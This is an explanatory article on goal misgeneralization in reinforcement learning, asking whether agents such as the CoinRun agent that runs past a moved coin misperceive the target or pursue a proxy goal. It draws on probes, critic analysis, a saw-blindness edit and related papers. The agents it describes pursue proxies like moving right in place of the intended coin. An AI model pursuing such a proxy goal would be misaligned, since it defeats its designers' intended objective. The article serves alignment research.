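# Goals tied to perceptual cues: when a system goes for the wrong target, is it misperceiving or wanting the wrong thing?

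## Why going to the wrong object can be an error of perception, of goal, or both

A robot, a game-playing program or an animal that goes after something has to pick it out from its surroundings. It usually relies on a cue, a perceptible feature such as colour, shape or place. The intended target is the object or state that the system was designed, instructed or selected to reach. Relying on the cue works because the cue and the intended target mostly occur together. When they do not, a system can keep all its skill and still end up at the wrong thing, and it is hard to say what kind of mistake it has made.

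Suppose designers train a simulated robot to fetch a mug in rooms where every mug is blue and nothing else is. They then run a conflict test, a scene that separates the cue from the intended target, with a white mug on one table and a blue book on another. The robot steers around the chairs, grips the book and carries it back, so its driving and grip are fine. This behavior fits three explanations. The robot may be unable to see white mugs, which would be a reason to improve its vision. It may have seen the mug well enough but only ever been after blue things, in which case better vision would change nothing. Or it may have mistaken the book for a mug.

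Real agents come close to the imagined one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained over a hundred agents in small mazes to reach an object of fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross (many then learned a second object). They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs per pair, and recorded which object it reached first and how often it reached neither. The agents mostly didn't dither, although nothing in training had settled how they should choose. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90 per cent of the held-back pairs. These agents tended to go by shape more than colour, though other agents have gone by colour.

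### Reward, policy and critic

Brown and Young used reinforcement learning, in which designers write a rule that gives the agent a number, the reward, after each step. Their agents received 1 for reaching the goal object and -0.1 for every other step, so shorter routes earned more reward in total. Over millions of steps, a learning algorithm adjusts a neural network to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The part of the agent that turns images into actions is the policy. Many agents also have a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come from the present situation, and the algorithm uses those estimates to improve the policy during training. At test, the policy alone chooses the actions, and the critic is of interest mainly as a second record of what the agent learned to value.

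The mug robot's reward rule refers to mugs, but the policy receives only images, not the rule. In the training rooms, a policy that heads for mugs earns exactly the same reward as one that heads for blue things. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call this goal-environment ambiguity, meaning that the same policies are optimal for both objectives under every condition available in training. They prove that in such cases, a training method that may output any policy that does perfectly in training may output one that optimizes the wrong objective elsewhere.

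A few white mugs in training may not be enough to remove the problem. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, consider training that, like real training, stops slightly short of the best possible average reward. If the share of scenes that separate the two goals is no bigger than this tolerated shortfall, training can accept a policy that pursues only the wrong goal. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.02, a white mug in one room out of a hundred would not rule out a policy that seeks blue things.

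### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways an agent can fail after a distribution shift, a change between training and test in what it encounters. In capability misgeneralization, the agent's skills break down, and it gets stuck or moves about at random. In goal misgeneralization, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. The paper's best-known agent learned a game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end.

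Their formal definition sets two conditions. The agent's reward at test must be low, and a goal-directed agent must explain its trajectory (the sequence of states and actions) better than a "device" does, meaning an unoptimized policy. To compare the explanations, take every candidate reward function R, ask how probable the trajectory τ would be if something were pursuing R, and average the answers, with more weight on goals that seemed likelier beforehand. Then do the same over a stock of devices d. The trajectory counts as goal-directed when the first average exceeds the second:

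p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)  >  p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η stands for the prior weights. Langosco and colleagues computed both sums for a simulated grid of squares, where each candidate goal had the form "reach this particular square". A policy that kept going to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. The probability was about 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and moved randomly when it started anywhere else. The definition therefore distinguishes purposeful failure from incompetence, at least where the sums are small enough to compute. It can't distinguish wanting the wrong thing from misperceiving, because a policy that mistakenly perceived the goal at the old square would take the same path and get the same score as one that aimed for that square regardless of what was there.

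Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add a condition about capability. They count a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal if one can view it as doing that task well, whether or not the system represents or desires the goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when behaviour at test is inconsistent with the intended goal but consistent with another, and the system is capable of the intended one. A system is "capable" of a task if one could quickly tune it to do the task well, compared with teaching it from scratch, by rewording its instructions or training it on a small amount of extra data. Shah and colleagues call this definition provisional, and it clearly depends heavily on what counts as "quickly".

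The definitions can disagree about the mug robot. Suppose two copies bring back the book by exactly the same route. The first copy's network carries some information about rims and handles that its policy doesn't use, so a little training with white mugs would probably make it fetch mugs. The second copy's network responds to blue but carries no information about shape, so it would have to learn to recognize mugs more or less from scratch. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, both copies misgeneralize the goal, because both earn little reward and move with evident purpose. Shah and colleagues would have to class the second copy's error as a failure of capability.

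An example in their appendix supports this reading of their condition. They describe a toy assistant that books flights by weighing cost, number of stops and night travel. It is capable of picking the most expensive flight, because someone could change a weight, but not the one with the fewest daytime legs, because that would need a feature it does not have. Likewise, the shape-blind robot is not capable of going for mugs, because it cannot detect shape.

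### A fault that fits neither clear example

Both groups illustrate capability failure by corrupting the agent's observations. In their slides for ICML, a machine-learning conference, Langosco and colleagues show an agent whose observations have altered contrast. Shah and colleagues took an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in a set order and flipped its view vertically. The agent got stuck near the top of the map.

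Both changes affect the whole image, so they impair everything that depends on it, including steering. A detector that responds to blue and misses mugs is also a perceptual fault, but a narrow one, because the robot still sees chairs and doorways normally. The robot therefore passes every competence check that doesn't involve recognizing a mug, and its behaviour looks just like that of a system with a wrong goal. The standard case of goal misgeneralization may also be a narrow perceptual fault. In their introduction, Langosco and colleagues write that an agent trained with the coin in a fixed position "might not recognize the coin" in another position, which describes a perceptual failure.

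They also roughly describe capabilities as an understanding of how the environment behaves, and goals as an understanding of the reward function. Recognizing a mug is hard to place in this scheme. It seems to belong with the goal, since a system can know exactly how rooms, wheels and grippers behave without it. Yet it is a visual skill, and a system could lose it while valuing mugs as much as before. The difficulty is worse for systems that only classify. Shah and colleagues list an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture, and they describe its misgeneralized goal as detecting snow. Recognition is that system's whole task, so it has no separate skill that could show it was "capable but misdirected". Langosco and colleagues concede that the two kinds of failure are hard to tell apart in such systems.

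Formal work tends to avoid the question by assuming accurate perception. In their main setting, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the policy observes the full layout of the level, and they treat limited views separately. In their account of honest answers, Friedl and colleagues stipulate that the agent is not mistaken about what it observes. These simplifications are sensible for the theorems, but they mean that the theory has little to offer on a robot whose errors begin in perception. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the overlap more directly. It deals with agents that propose targets to themselves and then estimate whether they can reach them. It accepts the split between goal and capability as an abstraction from behaviour, and argues that correcting an agent's false estimates about its targets reduces both kinds of failure.

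### Three readings, four scenes

We can first set aside the word "goal" and ask what the robot registers and what drives its action. This gives three possible readings of its trip.

- **Unseen target**: the robot has no usable signal of the white mug. The mug may be in plain view of the camera and still leave no trace that the policy could act on.
- **Ignored target**: the robot registers the mug, but the signal does not drive its action.
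- **Mistaken target**: the robot registers the book as being a mug, and fetches it as one.

If the robot fails to see the white mug, the error is one of perception, at least to begin with. If it sees the mug but ignores it, the error is one of goal. If it mistakes the book for a mug, its goal seems intact and only its perception wrong, provided there is good reason to say that it has a state that represents mugs and not simply blue things. These explanations can also combine, because they concern different objects. The robot might fail to register the white mug and also mistake the book for a mug. The same training can also produce errors of both perception and goal. If the robot only ever needed to detect blue, it may not have learned to recognise or value mugs independently of their colour.

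Testing the system in scenes beyond the conflict test can help us choose between the readings. The table shows what each reading predicts, assuming only one thing has gone wrong.

| Scene | Unseen target | Ignored target | Mistaken target |
|---|---|---|---|
| White mug alone | Finds it only by chance | Passes it by, or fetches it if nothing blue competes | Usually fetches it |
| Blue book alone | Fetches the book | Fetches the book | Fetches the book |
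| Both together | Fetches the book | Fetches the book | Fetches the book, sometimes the mug |
| Both together, mug larger and better lit | No change if the robot has no mug detector; otherwise more mugs | No change, or more mugs if the signal was merely too weak to win | More mugs |

Testing the robot with the book alone confirms that the cue is enough to attract it, but doesn't show whether the error is one of perception or goal. The other rows help distinguish the two. If the robot never approaches a white mug on its own, it probably isn't just mistaking books for mugs. If it switches to the mug as soon as the light improves, it must have wanted mugs to some degree all along.

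Two pairs of explanations remain indistinguishable in every row. A robot with no mug detector and a robot whose mug signal has no effect behave identically in all four scenes. A robot that mistakes the book for a mug can also match a robot that registers both objects correctly but is drawn more strongly to blue. Each would fetch the mug when it stands alone, mostly prefer the book when both are there, and shift towards the mug when the mug becomes more obvious. More scenes of the same type would not obviously help. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) calls attributing beliefs and goals from actions "very underdetermined" when both are uncertain. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives mathematical limits on how well behaviour alone can predict what an agent will do in a new setting, even assuming that a model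 of the world guides the agent.

Conflict tests in image recognition research have the same problem. In the standard version, which *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) reviews, a picture combines the shape of one category with the surface texture of another. Many networks name the texture where people name the shape. This shows which cue determines the answer, but not whether the network failed to detect the shape or detected it and didn't use it. Shape information can remain in the intermediate layers without determining the answer.

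The two cues in such pictures may not be equally easy to recognise. Kim et al. (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people identified the shape with an accuracy of 0.78 but the texture with only 0.42. In a redesigned set that presents the cues more clearly, the figures were 0.99 and 0.87. The last row of the table is included because a robot could choose a blue book over a white mug on a pale tablecloth without revealing much about its goal. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) also argues that a forced choice between two cues confuses how conspicuous a cue is with how much the system depends on it, and favours suppressing cues in a controlled way. The single-object scenes are a crude version of that method.

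### Evidence from inside the system

Separating the remaining pairs requires some access to what the system registers, independent of where it goes. Some designs provide this. *StopWatch* (2026) describes a navigator that searches for a named object, with a separate perception model that estimates whether the object is in view and how far away it is. For each failed run, the researchers could look up the model's estimates at the moment that decided the outcome. Errors about whether the goal was in view accounted for 43 per cent of failures on one test set, and errors in distance for another 26 per cent. When the perception model detects a goal that isn't there and the navigator stops, "mistaken target" is almost literally accurate. The model detected beds and couches reliably but often missed hangers, bottles and books, so making a target easier to see would matter for that system.

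Written reasoning can help in a similar way. *AgentVQA* (2026), a test of visual understanding in AI agents, has separate error categories for misidentifying an object and for reasoning to the right conclusion but then selecting the wrong option. Classifying errors is less reliable without a report or written reasoning. *EgoUseBench* (2026), a test for agents that use a web browser while receiving first-person images, has to rely on observable behaviour. It defines a perception error as acting on a visual property that the images contradict, and a linking error as selecting an item that conflicts with the request. The mug robot's trip could fit either category.

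The mug robot, like most agents that learn to turn images directly into actions, does not report what it sees. Investigators can still try to infer this from its internal activity. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did so with a language model that moved through a grid towards a goal square. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to recover from the model's activity what it had registered in each square, and then worked out the best moves on that recovered map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the recovered one. The model had received the entire grid as text, so information about a target can be lost or distorted before the model acts even when the input is complete.

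Even this evidence is incomplete, because a probe can find information that the policy doesn't use, or uses in some other form. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activity in single layers, at the positions where their probe had read the map, the model's moves did not change. The moves changed only when the researchers edited all layers at once, and only at certain other positions in the text. Similarly, decoding "white mug, left-hand table" from the robot's network would be strong evidence that the network held some information about the mug, but it would take an intervention to determine whether the robot had ignored a signal it could have used.

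## CoinRun: the coin, the wall and the direction right

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to measure how well trained agents play levels they have not seen. A character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. The character dies if it touches any of the obstacles in between, some of which move. The coin is the only source of reward. An episode ends when the character dies or reaches the coin, or after 1,000 steps. A program builds each level from a numerical seed, so researchers can generate as many new levels as they like.

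Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. In every level the coin, worth 10 points, lay at the right-hand end next to a wall. The agent chose each action from the current image, with no memory of earlier ones. For the test levels, the researchers put the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin and finished at the right-hand end. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) followed the same training recipe and showed their agent jumping endlessly against the end wall with the coin in view behind the agent.

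The result does not depend on one training run or one algorithm. Shah and colleagues replicated it with a different learning algorithm, a network with memory, and ten random seeds. In their earlier account of the experiment, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) also tested a CoinRun agent that other researchers had trained and published, and it too ran past the moved coin.

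### Coins collected by accident

The character has to cross most of the level to reach the end, and the coin often lies in its way, so a policy that ignored coins would still collect many of them. Armstrong and colleagues found that their standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels, which could be mistaken for partial success. To check, they ran a crude program that switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right, and it got the coin 55.50 per cent of the time. With so many levels, the gap of 3.63 points is far too large to be chance, but the trained agent needn't be seeking coins to produce it. It is better than the random program at avoiding monsters and lava, so it survives to run into more coins.

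Comparing those two agents mixes up skill and interest. A cleaner test keeps the same policy and hides the coin. Shah and colleagues did this, averaging over 1,000 episodes. The coin stayed where it was and still gave a reward, but it no longer appeared in the image. The agent trained with the coin at the end earned almost exactly the same reward as before. Langosco and colleagues also used an invisible coin, to calculate how often a policy that ignored coins would miss them. Their agent missed the coin less often than this baseline, even when every coin in training had been at the end. They do not explain the difference, which may reflect a weak pull towards the coin.

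Whether the coin is visible therefore makes little or no difference to what the agent does. This is better evidence than the videos of the agent running past the coin, but it still fits two of the three readings. Hiding the coin would change nothing whether the agent fails to see it or sees it and ignores it.

### Separating the wall from the direction

During training, three goals earned the same reward: getting the coin, getting to the end wall, and moving as far right as possible. The agent's behavior when the coin is moved is evidence against the coin as its goal, at least for an agent that can see the coin. But this test can't show whether the agent is pursuing the wall or the direction, because the wall is still on the right. Langosco and colleagues therefore examined the agent's critic and then tested the policy in a level with a different kind of wall.

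Only the coin gives a reward. *Understanding RL Vision*, an online article that analyses a CoinRun agent, explains that the critic's output therefore estimates the probability that the agent will complete the level, discounted for the time this will take. At the usual discount of 0.999 per step, a coin the agent is sure to reach in 100 steps is worth about 90 per cent of one it reaches immediately. The estimate should rise as the character nears the end, because fewer steps and fewer deadly obstacles remain. The important question here is which visible features make it rise.

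Langosco and colleagues collected 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin visible and some without, and averaged the critic's output over them. The output was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. The coin had no significant effect at any stage, even at the end, where it had always been in training.

They then made attribution maps to find out what in the end-of-level images raised the estimate. These maps score each pixel by how much the critic's output would change if that pixel changed slightly. The scores for the end wall were at least as large as those for the coin. The researchers used only the size of the scores because the sign is hard to interpret (a deadly buzzsaw sometimes appears to raise the expected reward), and they allow that the coin might matter somewhat. This could still be consistent with the average over the 950 images, since the effects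 would cancel out if the coin raised the estimate in some scenes and lowered it in others. But the comparison with and without a coin is more direct evidence, because it removes the whole object instead of estimating the effect of small changes to pixels.

The last experiment tested the wall, so far the better candidate for the agent's goal, by letting the character pass through it. An agent whose goal was the wall should stop there, or come back after overshooting. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on to the right every time, so the true rate of stopping is very probably below 3 per cent. In the typical episode that Langosco and colleagues plot, the critic's estimate peaked at around the 35th step, when the character was just to the left of the wall, but the policy then took the character away from that spot.

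The policy never practiced stopping beside a wall in training, because the episode ended as soon as the character touched the coin. The coin was also never to the character's left, so the policy may never have learned to turn back for anything. Having the wall as a goal would roughly mean heading for it whichever side it was on, and the test does show that the policy doesn't do that. Seeing the wall might still help keep the character moving right as it approaches.

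### A critic and a policy that disagree

Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic learned to favour the wall and the policy learned to favour moving right. They call the policy's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy" because the policy learns from the critic's estimates, and the critic had already substituted the wall for the coin.

The policy only has to choose the next action, and in CoinRun a good action nearly always includes a push to the right. jbkjr and Langosco call this an action-space proxy, meaning a rule that is simple in terms of the controls but corresponds to no simple feature of the image. Such a rule isn't enough for the critic, which has to estimate how close the character is to finishing. It needs some kind of landmark for that, and the wall at the end of every level can serve as one.

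*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives more general evidence that policies and critics need different information. Its example is an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The most compact representation that still allows perfect choices has two states, "accept" and "reject", and discards everything else about the parts. Garcin and colleagues also trained agents on Procgen, the suite of games that includes CoinRun, with separate visual networks for policy and critic. Compared with a shared network, the policy's network carried 23 per cent more information about which action the agent had taken, and the critic's carried 48 per cent less.

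This can't be the whole explanation for the CoinRun agent, whose policy and critic shared one visual network. Their disagreement must come from the layers above it. The critic's output responds to the wall, so the shared network carries information about the wall, and the policy's layers receive the same features. The policy could use that information to stop or turn back, but it goes straight through. This inference doesn't extend to the coin, because the critic's average output didn't respond to it.

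What "the agent's goal" means now depends on why one is asking. For predicting where the character will go, the relevant goal is the policy's, which is to move right. The critic's preference for the wall would matter again only if training resumed. Inferring the agent's goal from its critic would therefore give the wrong answer here. Langosco and colleagues point out that a critic could also learn the true value of coins while the policy pursued something else.

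Saying that the critic has a goal also slightly overstates what it does, because its output is a prediction of reward. Beside a wall with no coin, that prediction is false because no reward is coming. The critic may have detected the wall correctly, without mistaking it for a coin, and relied on a link between walls and reward that held in all 100,000 training levels.

### Whether the agent fails to recognize the coin

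On the mistaken-target reading, the agent mistakes some other object for the coin and goes to it. But the policy can move right without locating any object. It needs sight to get past monsters and gaps, but not to pick out a destination. The end wall was the only thing it could plausibly have confused with the coin, and it walks through the wall and keeps going. So the mistaken-target reading has very little support as an account of the policy.

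The unseen-target reading is harder to dismiss, and Langosco and colleagues lean towards it when they remark that such an agent might not recognize a moved coin. Suppose the agent does pursue coins but can detect them only beside an end wall, and has learned that they are found there. It would run past a coin in the middle of the level without detecting it. If it then reached the end and detected no coin, it might well continue through a passable wall. The passable-wall test therefore rules out the wall as a goal, but it doesn't rule out a coin goal combined with this limited ability to detect coins.

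*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) applied a behavioural test of intention to the same agent. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would be just as happy with a different action that was guaranteed to bring the outcome about. For example, someone who waters plants to make them grow would stop if the plants were certain to grow anyway. The standard CoinRun agent still heads for the end of the level when the coin is directly in front of it, so by this test it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places does change course, so it passes the test.

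The test assumes that the observer and the agent share a model of the situation. Ward and colleagues give an example of why this matters. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him by hitting the pedestrian, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. An agent that pursued coins but didn't recognize the object in front of it as a coin would fail the CoinRun test for much the same reason.

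Settling this requires evidence about what the agent registers, and the evidence from the critic is mixed. If the agent failed to recognize the coin only in unfamiliar places, the coin should have raised the critic's estimate in its usual place, but in the 950 images it did not. jbkjr and Langosco had earlier found such an effect when they used the tools from *Understanding RL Vision* on the agent published with that article. The coin contributed positively to the estimate in an ordinary level, but generally not once it had been moved. In a comment on their post, Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote the article, pointed out that the agent had been trained on a slightly different version of the game from the one in the test, so some of the change may be due to the version rather than the coin's position. Finding out whether coin detectors inside the network still respond to a moved coin requires a closer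 look at the network's features.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They let a CoinRun agent trained in the usual way ask for help in levels with moved coins. Whenever the agent seemed uncertain, an expert agent trained on such levels chose the next action. Across 1,000 levels, the agent rarely asked for help when it met the coin and asked most often at the far right wall. Trinh and colleagues suggest that it may be reacting to the missing coin, which would mean that it registers coins, at least in the old place. A simpler explanation is that the end of the level without a coin was new to it, because in training the episode would have been over by then.

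They then trained two helpers directly on the moved-coin levels. At every step, each helper chose whether the ordinary agent or the expert should act, and it earned reward when the pair reached the coin. One helper, which received the raw image, chose the expert 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the ordinary agent's internal activity from the layer just before the output. It chose the expert 6.1 per cent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 per cent with it absent. On inspection, its choices didn't depend on where the coin was, and it chose the expert near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

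Trinh and colleagues take this to suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. The comparison is useful because the second helper had an incentive to find the coin in the agent's activity and apparently didn't. But the incentive was weaker than it looks. By asking for help near ledges, this helper beat every realistic method of asking for help, and even the expert playing alone, so it had little need for a faint coin signal. It also read from the last layer before the output. An earlier layer might register the coin and later layers discard it, as in the assembly-line example, where only the information needed to choose an action survives.

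The agent probably has little usable information about the coin by the time its policy chooses an action. That favours "unseen" over "ignored", and makes the remark about not recognizing the coin reasonable. But it doesn't follow that misperception explains where the agent goes. Nobody has found a state in this agent that represents coins and drives its behaviour, and a policy of moving right would produce the same behaviour without one. Better perception would help an agent that was looking for coins, but it might only give this agent a coin detector that its policy doesn't use.

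### What changed the behaviour

The simplest fix is to place the coin randomly in some training levels. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with different shares of these levels and found that 2 per cent was enough to improve the agents' behaviour greatly. A commenter on the post by jbkjr and Langosco took their graph to show failures falling to about a third. Larger shares helped more.

It is surprising that moving the coin in only 2 per cent of training levels was enough. An agent that always runs right still gets a moved coin more than half the time. If the rate is the 59 per cent that Armstrong and colleagues measured, an agent that ignored the coin in those levels would lose less than 1 per cent of the available reward. According to the theory of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, imperfect training can leave such a small shortfall uncorrected. Their result shows only that the wrong goal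 may survive, and in CoinRun it mostly did not. In their own experiments, in small grid worlds, ordinary random variation of the levels did leave agents with the wrong goal. Methods that pick training levels by regret, the gap between the reward an agent gets and the most it could get, were more robust, though not in every case.

The 2 per cent result doesn't establish that the agent already had a coin signal that only needed connecting to its policy, as the ignored-target reading would have it. Two per cent of 100,000 levels is about 2,000 levels, and the agent played them repeatedly over 200 million steps, which is plenty of practice for learning to detect a yellow coin from nothing. The moved coins also created training pressure to develop a detector and, at the same time, to make the policy follow it.

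Shah and colleagues varied the range of positions instead. When the coin could lie anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level during training, the agent collected coins anywhere in the level at test. It had never encountered a coin in the left four-fifths, so its ability to detect coins was not tied to the positions where it had learned about them. This is evidence against the idea that a network of this kind can't recognize a coin in an unfamiliar position. But this agent had needed to find coins in training, so its success is little evidence of whether the original agent could detect them at all. A more telling experiment would freeze the original agent's visual network and retrain only the layers that choose actions. If the agent quickly learned to collect moved coins, the visual network must already have carried information about the coin.

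Armstrong and colleagues repaired the agent without any reward from the test levels. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), is proprietary, but they describe its main steps. The agent first trains as usual, with the coin at the end. It then explores 50 levels with moved coins, going mainly right, and stores the images from the first 50 steps. The algorithm compares these images with the rewarded and unrewarded scenes from training and produces two hypotheses about what the reward was for, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. A "prudent" version of the agent maximizes the average of the two. In the full version, a person looks at one image typical of each hypothesis and picks the correct one. The agent then trains for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

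| Agent | What guides it in the test levels | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Random right-mover | Nothing beyond a fixed set of rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | The policy it learned with coins at the end | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | The average of the two reward hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE agent | The coin hypothesis, picked by a person | 71.70% |

The full ACE agent turns back for a coin it has passed, in the same level where the standard agent keeps jumping at the wall. But it still fails to get the coin in more than a quarter of levels.

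ACE's algorithm finds two features that could each have been the goal of the game, a step that resembles perception. A person then decides between them with a single answer, which resembles choosing a goal. ACE's success shows that the images contain enough information to tell a coin from the end of a level. But the algorithm worked from stored images, not from the standard agent's internal activity, so the coin hypothesis could be sound even if that agent had never detected a coin.

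The extra training also took only 100,000 steps, one two-thousandth of the original 200 million. That is probably few enough for Shah and colleagues to class the agent as capable of pursuing the coin, and so to count its original behaviour as goal misgeneralization. But we can't tell from the success rates whether the extra training taught the policy to follow a coin signal it already had or to detect the coin in the first place.

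## A CoinRun agent edited to be blind to one hazard

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton and colleagues tried to give a well-trained CoinRun agent a purely perceptual fault. They changed some of its weights, the numbers set by training, so that it would stop seeing circular saws. Because they made the fault themselves, they knew where in the network it was, which nobody knows for the agent that runs past the coin.

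Their agent had trained for about 2 billion steps and failed roughly one level in 200. It had no memory, so each action depended on a single image of 64 by 64 pixels. The image passed through five convolutional layers, which scanned it for local patterns, and then through three layers that combined the results. The last layer had ten outputs, nine for the available actions and one for the critic's estimate of success. The policy and critic therefore shared every layer before the last.

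### Finding the saw feature

Hilton and colleagues worked mainly on the third convolutional layer, where they could recognize what the features responded to. At each position in the image, this layer produces 32 numbers, one for each of its channels. A channel can respond to saws without affecting anything the agent does, so the researchers also wanted to know which responses mattered. They used attribution, a method that divides the critic's estimate among the channels and positions. Let A be the layer's activity for one image and F the rest of the network, which turns that activity into an estimate. Each element of A then gets the share

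attribution = A × (average slope of F with respect to A, as all the activity grows from zero to its actual level)

Each share is therefore the strength of a response multiplied by how much the estimate depends on that response. The shares add up to the estimate minus what the network would output if all the layer's responses were zero.

The researchers calculated these shares for a few thousand images and used a compression technique to find a small number of recurring patterns. They labelled each pattern by looking at the parts of the images that activated it most. The main patterns were for coins, saws, enemies moving left, and a mixed group of anything moving right, including the agent's own character. The labels are approximate. For instance, the coin pattern also responded to a small white square that this version of the game paints in the top left corner when the character runs right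 at full speed.

To remove a feature, they changed the weights of the next layer. If v is the direction in the 32 channels that corresponds to saws, the edit multiplies those weights by the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

which removes the part of the activity that lies along v and leaves the rest. The saw direction turned out to be almost a single channel, so the edit came close to disconnecting one channel out of 32.

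They then ran each agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the failures. They also ran the original agent with the saws still deadly but missing from the image.

| Agent | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Saw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
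| Original, saws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the saw feature raised deaths at saws from 37 to 1,276, while other failures hardly changed. The agent could still time its jumps and avoid enemies. The enemy edit was slightly less selective, since deaths from enemies moving right also rose, from 12 to 97. Enemies can change direction, so some of these deaths may have been caused by enemies that the agent missed while they were moving left.

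### Blind to saws or indifferent to them

Someone who watched the edited agent without knowing about the edit might well conclude that it didn't mind saws, and the failure rates also fit that conclusion. An agent that detected every saw but gave them no weight would also run into them. So would an agent that detected them but took them to be harmless. That is a separate possibility because a saw matters in this game only by ending the episode before the character reaches the coin.

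The best reason to call the agent "blind" is that the edit comes early, before the policy and the critic separate, so both lose the signal. The network was also built without the shortcut connections that let information skip layers in many networks of this type. An agent that was merely indifferent would still have the saw signal in its later layers, and a little retraining of the last layer could make it avoid saws again, or seek them out if the reward changed. The same retraining would do less for the edited agent, because it could use only the information about saws that other channels still carried.

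Even so, the third layer's saw channel still responds to saws; the next layer just no longer uses the response. A probe trained on the third layer would find the saws easily, and one could argue that the agent registers them and ignores them. The edit therefore looks like blindness or indifference depending on where perception ends. It seems more reasonable to count something as perceived only if the rest of the system can use it. A person with a severed optic nerve is blind even though the retina still responds to light. By that standard, to the extent that the edit works, the agent doesn't see the saws.

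When the saws were made invisible, the agent died at them in 32.20 per cent of levels. A completely indifferent agent would presumably die about as often, so this control can't directly distinguish blindness from indifference, but it does provide a scale for measuring the edit's effect. The edit raised deaths at saws by 12.39 percentage points out of a possible 31.83, or about 39 per cent of the way to complete blindness. Hilton and colleagues tried repeating the procedure, but could not get beyond about 50 per cent without damaging other skills. They concluded that the network had other ways of detecting saws.

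This incomplete result is mild evidence against indifference. When information about a saw gets through by another route, the later layers still use it to keep the character away, which they would not do if the edit had removed the agent's tendency to avoid saws. But a general weakening of that tendency could produce the same average. Looking at individual saws could distinguish the two explanations. A partly blind agent should fail to detect some saws and keep its usual distance from the others, whereas a less cautious agent should pass closer to all of them.

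### The false coin

Hilton and colleagues also found perceptual errors that they had not created. They searched for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the critic's estimates implied, which happens when something unexpected occurs or an estimate is wrong. At one such moment, the estimate jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, which happened to be next to a wall, for a coin.

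The clearest case of a mistaken target in CoinRun is a patch of background scenery that raised the critic's estimate for one step. An end wall can raise the estimate simply because such walls predicted reward throughout training. The scenery had not predicted reward, so it could raise the estimate only by looking like something that had.

Only coins give reward, so the feature presumably came to raise the critic's estimate because it usually responded to coins. This gives some basis for calling its response to the scenery an error. One could object that the feature represented only yellowish curves beside walls, and so made no mistake. Hilton and colleagues suspect that the agent recognizes objects by small arrangements of pixels, since the game requires little more.

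Neither the false coin nor a false saw lasted long enough to change what the agent did. The false saw was the agent's own character, coloured grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background. It briefly lowered the estimate from 94 to 85 per cent. A real saw was also in view, but the character caused most of the drop. These mistakes are therefore good evidence about what the network registers, but no evidence about what it pursues. A false coin that stayed in view, somewhere off the character's normal route, would have tested both.

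### The same tools on moved coins

jbkjr and Langosco, who had seen the coin lose its positive contribution to the critic's estimate once it was moved, also repeated the search for features. In ordinary levels, one feature had clearly stood for coins. In the new levels, coins turned up in several features, some of which mixed them with saws and others with coloured ground, and none detected a coin independently of its surroundings. They called the results somewhat inconclusive, since the network was sensitive to the coin in some way that they could not pin down. In one episode that they followed from start to finish, the estimate may have risen a little at the coin, but it rose far more as the character approached the end wall.

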